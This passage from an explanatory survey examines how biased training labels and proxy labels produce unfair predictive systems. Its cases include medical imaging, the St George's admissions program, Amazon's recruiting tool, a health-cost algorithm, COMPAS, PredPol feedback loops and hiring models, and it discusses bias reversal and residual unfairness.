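Newer models also show these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested models trained on images together with text. On one large collection of chest X-rays, the underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. The study's 2024 preprint reports that underdiagnosis was significantly more common for certain groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. The invented example produces the same pattern, so the pattern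 alone does not show that a model uses race, sex or age.

### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

A network encodes an attribute if someone can infer it from the network's internal numbers. The network relies on the attribute if that information changes its predictions. A network can encode an attribute without relying on it, because later layers may ignore the information.

An experiment by Ceccon and colleagues illustrates the difference between images containing information about sex and a model using it. Their chest X-rays revealed patients' sex almost perfectly, but a clear gap between men and women appeared only after the team deliberately mislabeled some of the sick women. A model could then use sex to fit the labels better.

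For photographs, researchers can test what a model relies on by changing the person and leaving the background alone. It is much harder to change the signs of race in an X-ray without also changing signs of disease, so tests on medical images are usually less direct. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) added a second output to a diagnostic network to predict a sensitive attribute. By adjusting how this output affected training, they produced networks that encoded the attribute more or less strongly. If the difference in performance between groups grows as the encoding gets stronger, the network is probably using the attribute as a shortcut; otherwise, the difference probably has another cause. Brown and colleagues found cases of unfairness that shortcuts did not explain.

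In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied X-rays and images of skin and eyes and concluded that diagnostic models use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for these shortcuts could narrow the gaps between groups on data similar to the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. This is stronger evidence that models rely on demographic information than their ability to predict race, though making a model encode less about an attribute may also weaken related signs of disease.

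*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) formally defines a model as not relying on a set of unwanted attributes if its predictions are statistically independent of those attributes among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this condition is the same as equalised odds. A model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, for example, would violate it by mostly detecting signs of old age, which often accompany the disease.

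Kavak and colleagues prove that, under their causal assumptions, a model that meets this condition is free of the unwanted influences. The data must include exceptions to the usual pattern, such as young patients with the disease, or no method can separate the two signals. The condition also depends on the true label, so it fails as a safeguard if the recorded diagnoses are biased. A model can also be free of the unwanted influences and still violate the condition. The model in the invented X-ray example never uses a patient's group to interpret an image, but it violates the condition because it misses more ill patients in group B.

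## Deployed systems trained on past decisions and proxy labels

Schools, employers, hospitals, courts and police forces have used or tested programs that score people or places. The training label is usually either a past decision by the organisation's own staff or a proxy such as an arrest. Case reports can show that a system treated groups unequally, but they can show why only if investigators knew what the label was and had a better measure to compare it with, which is rare. They also cannot show how common the problem is, because several of the best-known cases came to light only through insiders.

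| System | Label | Who produced the label | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions program at a London medical school | selectors' gradings of applicants | the school's staff | the program, after two lecturers alerted a regulator |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | not public | not public | nothing |
| US program that selects patients for extra care | medical costs in the following year | insurers, from claims | scores, inputs, label and medical records at one hospital |
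| COMPAS risk scores for defendants | new charges within two years (its makers' benchmark) | police and prosecutors | scores and court records, but not the model |
| PredPol crime forecasts | recorded crimes | police, partly from residents' reports | the published algorithm, but not the company's raw data |

### An admissions program built to match its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected three quarters of about 2,500 applicants a year on the written application alone. Franglen, who was one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants. He hoped that a program would save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

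The label was the selection panel's grading. The medical editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The published accounts describe a person adjusting rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but the aim was the same as in supervised classification.

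The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the responsible UK regulator, investigated and found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum. Lowry and Macpherson write that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

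Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who alerted the Commission, describes the discovery in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020). In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a "male/Caucasian", which meant an interview, and 37 as a "female/non Caucasian", which meant rejection. Only race and sex changed, so this directly tested whether the program relied on them. Collier published his account 34 years later, but IEEE Spectrum's account supports it. The two penalties reported there add up to the same 18-point difference, although in Collier's account a higher score was worse.

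Earlier checks had failed. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. When other staff questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

The Commission officially found that the program had discriminated, and published its report in February 1988. That month, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

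It is harder to establish that all the bias came from the human selectors. Lowry and Macpherson say the program introduced no new bias, and cite its close match with the panel. But IEEE Spectrum's account implies that the program and the panel disagreed about 5–10% of 2,000 applicants. That is 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have been denied an interview because of discrimination, so the program could have been noticeably more or less prejudiced than the panel and still matched it this closely. Franglen's statement that the rules came from past admissions is better evidence, as is Collier's recollection that many of the staff were racist and sexist.

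Admissions figures alone would not have revealed the bias at St George's. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so an outsider would probably have investigated Westminster first. Nobody knew what share of applicants to either school had such names. St George's was easier to investigate because its computer program contained explicit penalties, whereas human selectors elsewhere never had to write theirs down.

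### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence about Amazon's tool is much thinner, although writers often cite it as an example of a model that learned from prejudiced hiring. The evidence comes mainly from a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), whose sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project.

According to the sources, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. Some of the sources said that the tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's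 colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

This was machine learning in the modern sense, but the article never states what the label was. Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, ten years of résumés mostly from men, but that explanation is incomplete. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would be rare, but it would not predict rejection, so training a model on those hiring decisions would give it no basis for penalising the word.

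Something must therefore have linked the word to a worse label. Recruiters may have hired a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men, whether from prejudice or for another reason. Or the team may have used the résumés of successful employees as positive examples and compared them with a different pool that contained more women. In that case, the model would have learned the link from how the team assembled the data, even if every hiring decision had been fair. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

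Amazon edited the models to ignore the particular terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. That concern fits the experiments on biographies, in which classifiers used other words after researchers removed the explicit signs of gender. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources said its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

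It is also unclear whether the tool harmed any applicant. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Outsiders can test newer language models more directly by giving them matched résumés, as a later section describes.

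### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The best evidence about a deployed system concerns a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Patients with complex illnesses get dedicated nurses and additional appointments, which are expensive, so hospitals try to select the people who need them most. By industry estimates, commercial programs of this type score about 200 million people a year.

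In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had the patients' medical records and, unusually for a commercial product, the program's scores, inputs and label. The program used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

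At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The program's scores were nevertheless roughly calibrated to costs, the label, for both groups, as expected of a well-trained model. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But costs were a biased measure of need, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

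Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to take time off work, even with insurance. Black patients may also trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. In one trial that randomly assigned doctors, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2, and the difference in costs, the label, did not fully reflect this. Black patients had higher average costs ($8,442 compared with $7,540) and slightly higher average scores, and they made up 18% of the patients in the program but only 12% of the sample. Someone who looked only at costs, scores and enrolment might have concluded that the program favoured Black patients.

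The researchers first simulated how selection would change without the disparity. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but it used patients' actual conditions, which no model could predict perfectly.

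In a more realistic test, the team changed only the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
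|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the training label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Because the data, inputs and training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the disparity. Predictive performance differed much less, so a developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

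There were plausible reasons to use costs as the label. The extra care was meant partly to reduce spending, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

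The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so their records may have missed more illness. If so, the study understated the bias. The study found that doctors' decisions about whom to enrol corrected only a small part of the bias.

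Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, but they released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel used that dataset in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) to test whether the inputs also affect how much of a proxy label's bias a model learns. They trained two models to predict future costs. One had 150 inputs, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details.

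The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the program had. It also selected more Black patients. Past costs presumably help predict future costs partly because the same barriers to care persist from year to year. A model given past costs can therefore predict the label better but predict need less well.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same choice of label. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias. However, developers can make this comparison only if their data already include a better label.

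### What re-arrest measures

American courts use COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). For *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that made COMPAS well known, journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. They could not inspect the model, which was proprietary.

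ProPublica found that, among defendants with no recorded reoffence, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Later work proved that a tool generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions if the groups' recorded reoffence rates differ. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of this research treated the recorded outcomes as the truth.

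New arrests and charges are proxy labels for offending, and the direction of their bias depends on the type of crime. For drug and traffic offences, which police often discover through patrols and stops, there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A model trained on these arrests would overestimate minorities' offending relative to white people's.

Researchers have tended to trust arrests for violent crime more, because police have less choice about whether to make them. Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with a single offender and a single victim, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

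| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

Overall, the police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. If 100 white people and 100 Black people each committed one simple assault and were arrested at these rates, the label would record 56 white reoffenders and 42 Black ones. A model trained on that label would underestimate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, the opposite of the error for drug crime.

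Much of the difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each of these areas, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into some crimes with Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with investigations.

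These figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and some victims may have described the offender wrongly. The study shows that arrests for violent crime are not a neutral record of offending, but it does not show that race itself caused the differences in arrests, because the estimated effect of an offender's race changed with the set of crimes analyzed. Arrests are also a very incomplete record of some crimes. Most reported rapes do not lead to an arrest, so a low re-arrest rate would reveal little about how often sex offenders reoffend.

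The COMPAS files that many researchers reuse also contain a simpler error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up was possible only for people screened by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this limit to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. Someone screened in late 2014 could therefore stay in the data if they reoffended but would be dropped if they did not. This made the reoffence rates too high, apart from any problem with using arrests to measure reoffending.

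### When more information makes a risk score worse

A biased label can also reverse the meaning of an input, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show for neighbourhoods with different levels of policing. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, and the same 500 people in each commit an offence every year. Police catch 80% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the other. The table gives figures for the residents who had no arrest in the first year.

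| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest in the first year | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, people who offend in the second year | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Of these, people whom police arrest in the second year | 80 (13%) | 80 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in a heavily policed neighbourhood, because an offender there would probably have been caught. Yet a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and address would give residents with clean records there a higher risk score than people with clean records elsewhere. Without addresses, the model would give both groups the same score, and would predict offending more accurately but arrests less accurately.

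Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general rule. Under certain conditions, a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it correlates positively with the proxy label and negatively with the true target, or the reverse. The correlation with the true target is usually unknown. The team analysed 25,918 cases of people arrested for felonies in one US county but had to simulate their later offending. Adding the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumed relationships between neighbourhood and crime but not under others.

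### Crime forecasts that change their own training data

If police use a model to decide where to patrol, the patrols affect which crimes enter the model's next training set. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem using drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime-forecasting software to police. It considers only the type, place and time of past crimes. Based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, it predicts the following crime rate for area r at time t:

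λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μᵣ is the area's background rate, and tᵢ is the time of each earlier recorded crime. Each crime initially raises the forecast by θω, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. The company fits the parameters to data, so this is a trained model even though its form is simple.

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland police records with estimates of drug use, which they made by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug crimes were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

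The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It mostly selected places already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups and the algorithm did not use race as an input.

This first result assumed that patrols did not affect the number of recorded crimes. Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop with four steps:

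1. The algorithm uses past records to forecast the crime rate in each square of a grid.
2. Police patrol the squares with the highest forecasts.
3. The patrols increase the number of recorded crimes there, by an assumed 20%.
4. The additional records raise later forecasts for the same squares.

For example, suppose one square would normally have 25 recorded crimes and another 24. If police patrol only the first, the 20% increase raises its total to 30, so its lead grows from one crime to six and it is more likely to receive the next patrol. In the Oakland simulation, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares kept rising relative to the rate elsewhere. The 20% increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but does not measure one in a real police force.

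Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a small difference in crime rates between areas can lead to an extreme result. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. A visit uncovers a crime with probability 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If visits were proportional to the crime rates, A would receive 10/21, or 47.6%, of them.

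Suppose the officer starts by dividing visits equally between the two areas. Area A then supplies 47.6% of the new records. If the officer divides the next visits in proportion to those records, B has both a higher crime rate and more visits, so A's share of the next records falls to 45.2%. Each round multiplies the ratio of A's records to B's by 10/11. A's share is 28% after ten rounds and less than 1% after 50. Ensign and colleagues use a model that keeps all the old records, which slows the process, but they prove that B still receives all the visits in the long run.

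If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and on luck. When each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area eventually receives more than 90% of the visits. Sending the officer to a random area each day would avoid this and reveal that the crime rates are equal, so the skew comes from how the records are collected.

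Residents' reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for A's long-run share of visits:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

Here s is A's share of residents' reports, and κ is the total weighted rate of those reports divided by the weighted difference between the rates at which patrols discover crime in B and A. The table applies the formula to crime rates of 10% and 11%, assuming residents' reports follow the same rates.

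| Weight given to crimes that patrols discover | A's long-run share of visits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

With equal weights, the loop shifts visits by only about one percentage point. The shift becomes extreme when almost all the records come from patrols. That is more plausible for drug possession, which often has no victim to report it, than for burglary. But residents' reports can introduce their own bias if some communities are less willing to call the police.

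A main objection to the Oakland study was its use of drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum answered that drug crime was useful because health surveys provided an independent measure of it. She also argued that any records shaped by uneven policing or reporting would raise the same problem.

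Critics also objected that the study estimated drug use by where people live, although people sometimes use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than selling, and that most drug use happens indoors. More importantly, the feedback simulation does not depend on the estimates of drug use. The study uses those estimates to argue that the original records were biased, but patrols could distort later records even if the original ones were accurate.

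The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent studies of such software are scarce because the companies have not released their raw data. The Oakland study is therefore evidence of what the published algorithm would do with one city's records, not of where any police force sent its officers.

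## Comparisons with human decision-makers

Some models trained on the decisions of prejudiced people repeat that prejudice, a pattern often called "bias in, bias out", but others treat the disadvantaged group better than those people did. Under certain conditions, more prejudice in the data even makes a model more favourable to that group. Much depends on whether the label records a person's decision or the outcome that followed it, and on how people chose the cases whose outcomes are known.

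### Selective labels in police searches

Police officers usually learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, only if they search that person. Search outcomes are therefore selective labels, like a bank's records of who repaid a loan.

Suppose officers stop 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, which behave alike. In each group, 200 people behave very suspiciously, and 50% of them carry contraband. Another 300 behave somewhat suspiciously, and 20% carry it. The other 500 behave normally, and 4% carry it. The true rate of carrying contraband is therefore 18% in both groups.

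In a hypothetical example, officers are prejudiced against group B. They search members of group A only for very suspicious behaviour, but search members of B for somewhat suspicious behaviour too. They find contraband on 100 of the 200 people they search in A and 160 of the 500 they search in B. The records show each person's group but not their behaviour, so a model's predictions depend on the label its developer chooses.

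| Label | People in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | those searched | 50% | 32% |
| Searched | everyone stopped | 20% | 50% |
| Searched and contraband found | everyone stopped | 10% | 16% |

Because the officers were prejudiced against group B, they searched many of its members who were unlikely suspects, so a model trained on search outcomes rates group B as the lower risk. A model trained to predict searches reproduces the officers' prejudice, as does a model trained on the combined label, which counts everyone the officers did not search as innocent.

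### How prejudice can favour its victims

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call the result in the table's top row "bias reversal" and prove that it holds more generally. Their argument has five steps:

1. An officer estimates the chance that a person is carrying contraband from everything the officer can see, including behaviour that the records omit.
2. The officer searches white people if this chance is at least c, and Black people if it is at least c − τ. The number τ measures the officer's prejudice.
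3. The training data contain outcomes only for people above the cut-off. They carry contraband more often than other people with the same recorded characteristics, so a model trained on them overestimates everyone's risk.
4. A larger τ brings lower-risk Black people into the data, which reduces the overestimate for Black people. The overestimate for white people stays the same.
5. If τ reaches c, officers search every Black person they stop, and the overestimate for Black people disappears.

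The model's prediction for people with the same race and recorded characteristics is μ + E[U | U ≥ T], where μ is their true average risk, U is the officer's estimate for one person minus μ, and T is the officer's cut-off minus μ. Prejudice lowers T for Black people, and lowering a cut-off cannot raise the average of the values above it.

Prejudice can also reduce the number of labels for a group. A manager who demands stronger evidence of ability from Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will tend to be more productive than white employees with the same recorded qualifications. A model trained on employees' productivity would then overrate Black applicants and select more of them. Similarly, if a college admits one group on weaker evidence, a model trained on its students' results could underrate that group.

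Bias reversal does not make a model fair, because Black people might still receive higher risk scores than white people for other reasons. Rambachan and Roth show only that Black people's scores would have been at least as high if the officers had been unprejudiced.

They illustrated the theory with records of New York City's "stop, question and frisk" programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches, so they knew every outcome, and treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the evidence missing from the model's data. They then introduced bias by "undoing" the searches with the lowest predicted risk, using a lower cut-off for Black people than for white people. They always kept half of the searches, and the share involving Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

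As the added prejudice grew, a model trained on the remaining search outcomes placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more. The simulation measures only the effect of the added prejudice, because New York's officers had already chosen whom to search.

### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal requires officers to use relevant evidence that is missing from the data. If they relied only on recorded characteristics, searched and unsearched people with the same recorded characteristics would carry contraband at the same rate, so there would be no overestimate for prejudice to reduce.

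The outcomes must also be correct. Officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore contraband carried by white people create label bias, which a model can inherit. The theory also assumes that prejudiced officers apply different cut-offs to different groups. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that the result may differ if officers instead rely on stereotypes or judge one group's behaviour less accurately.

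Finally, the model must be able to tell the groups apart. If the inputs omit race and contain only imperfect proxies for it, the effect can fall on the wrong group. Suppose prejudice leads officers to search additional Black people whose recorded characteristics are more common among white people. Their low rate of contraband then reduces the predicted risk mainly for white people.

### Fairness corrections based on the wrong people

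*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded characteristics. In that case, a model trained on a bank's borrowers can learn the correct chance of repayment for all applicants. Prejudice in the bank's past lending still affects the model if a developer adjusts it to satisfy equal opportunity but checks the adjustment only on people who received loans.

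Suppose a score from 0 to 100 gives each applicant's chance of repaying. In both group A and group B, the scores of applicants who would repay are spread evenly between 50 and 100. The bank used to lend to members of A if they scored above 50, but to members of B only if they scored above 75. A developer now wants to accept 80% of the creditworthy people in each group. Among past borrowers, cut-offs of 60 for A and 80 for B achieve this. Among all applicants, the same cut-offs accept 80% of creditworthy people in A but only 40% in B.

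Kallus and Zhou describe a bank that gave group A more "benefit of the doubt". They prove that, under certain conditions, a supposedly fair classifier disadvantages the same group as the bank's original decisions did.

The researchers also used New York's stop-and-frisk records to train a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon on someone police suspected of carrying one. They adjusted the model to wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group, then reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people wrongly targeted stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. Adjusting the model for equalised odds also left a gap, with rates from 15% for non-Hispanic white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

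These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped did not differ in other ways from the people they didn't stop. This is doubtful, because those other characteristics include whatever made officers suspicious. A bank that keeps its rejected applications can correct for selection better by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the applicants it rejected.

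The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the evidence people used. Rambachan and Roth explain how prejudice can change a model's predictions, while Kallus and Zhou show that it can distort a fairness correction even if the predictions are right.

### Why inconsistent recruiters can produce a better model

A model trained on people's past decisions can also make better decisions than they did. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) analyses a recruiter who chooses between two types of candidate to interview. The better type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but random influences, such as mood or the weather, lead the recruiter to choose the better type with probability q.

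The label is 1 for candidates who were interviewed and passed, and 0 for everyone else. This resembles the combined label in the police example, so it understates the better type's advantage. The label's average is qp₁ for the better type and (1 − q)p₀ for the other. A model that always chooses the type with the higher average will choose the better one if q is greater than p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one third when the pass rates are 60% and 30%.

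| How often the recruiter chooses the better type | Average label, better type | Average label, weaker type | Pass rate of recruiter's choices | Pass rate of model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

A model trained on data from a perfectly consistent but biased recruiter copies the recruiter's bias. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the recruiter because it eliminates the recruiter's occasional good choices. If the recruiter is inconsistent enough, the data contain so many successes by the better type of candidate that the model always chooses that type. The larger the real difference in quality between the types, the less inconsistency is needed for this to happen.

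The random influences must be unrelated to the candidates' quality. Cowgill also shows that no amount of inconsistency in choosing candidates will help if the interviewers mark down the better type severely enough. A developer may not notice which situation applies, because a model that copies consistent, biased decisions fits past data better than one that corrects inconsistent decisions.

Cowgill tested a résumé-screening model at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the human screeners nor the interviewers knew about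 the experiment.

Human screeners chose about half of the model's candidates anyway. Automatic selection added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected. These additional candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added or deleted.

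Cowgill reports that the model led to more hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral, and that the productivity gains came from such non-traditional candidates. The experiment gives strong evidence that the model chose better candidates than the screeners, but weaker evidence about why. The March 2020 draft has headings but no text for its sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise. Cowgill warns that bias by race or sex may be too consistent for a model to overcome, even where recruiters are inconsistent about qualities such as grades.

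The theory also shows that a model's weights can be misleading, because the model's effect depends on what would have happened without it. A model that gives lower scores to people without experience may still help them if human screeners penalised inexperience more.

### A model that deliberately explores

A model can also be designed to experiment instead of relying on recruiters' inconsistency. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared the two approaches using 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. They trained models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from January 2018 to April 2019.

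An ordinary supervised model predicted who would be hired if interviewed, and selected the applicants with the highest scores. An exploring model added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

The bonus B is larger for people with unusual characteristics and shrinks as the model gets data on more people like them. Suppose the data recorded only whether someone had a theatre degree, and 5% of the 2,617 people interviewed in the training period had one. The bonus would be about 17 percentage points for applicants with the degree and 1 point for everyone else. The model would therefore select some theatre graduates for interview despite lower predicted chances than other applicants, to learn how they perform.

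Each method selected the same number of applicants.

| Method | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share of those selected | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half but increased women's share. A model can therefore be better than human decision-makers for one disadvantaged group and worse for another.

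Both models had access to race and sex. When Li and colleagues removed both from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. A supervised model with quotas that matched the applicant pool did no better than the recruiters, with only about 10% of its choices likely to be hired. They suggest that the quotas forced the model to choose a fixed number of minority applicants from each small batch, however strong that batch was.

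The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants without an interview would have done. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' chances from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters could spot weak candidates in ways the data did not capture. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could test for this skill by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. Applicants selected by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no such skill.

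This also helps to explain why the supervised model did not show bias reversal, even though its label was an outcome known only for selected people. Reversal requires recruiters to use informative evidence that is missing from the data, and there was little sign that they did. The outcome was also the result of another human judgement, and the records cannot show whether interviewers judged Black and Hispanic people fairly. These groups received less than 5% of the jobs, about half their share of interviews.

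Li and colleagues tested the models on past data, so the exploring model could learn from an applicant it selected only if recruiters had also interviewed that person. They had job performance data for too few employees to tell whether the applicants it selected would have been better workers.

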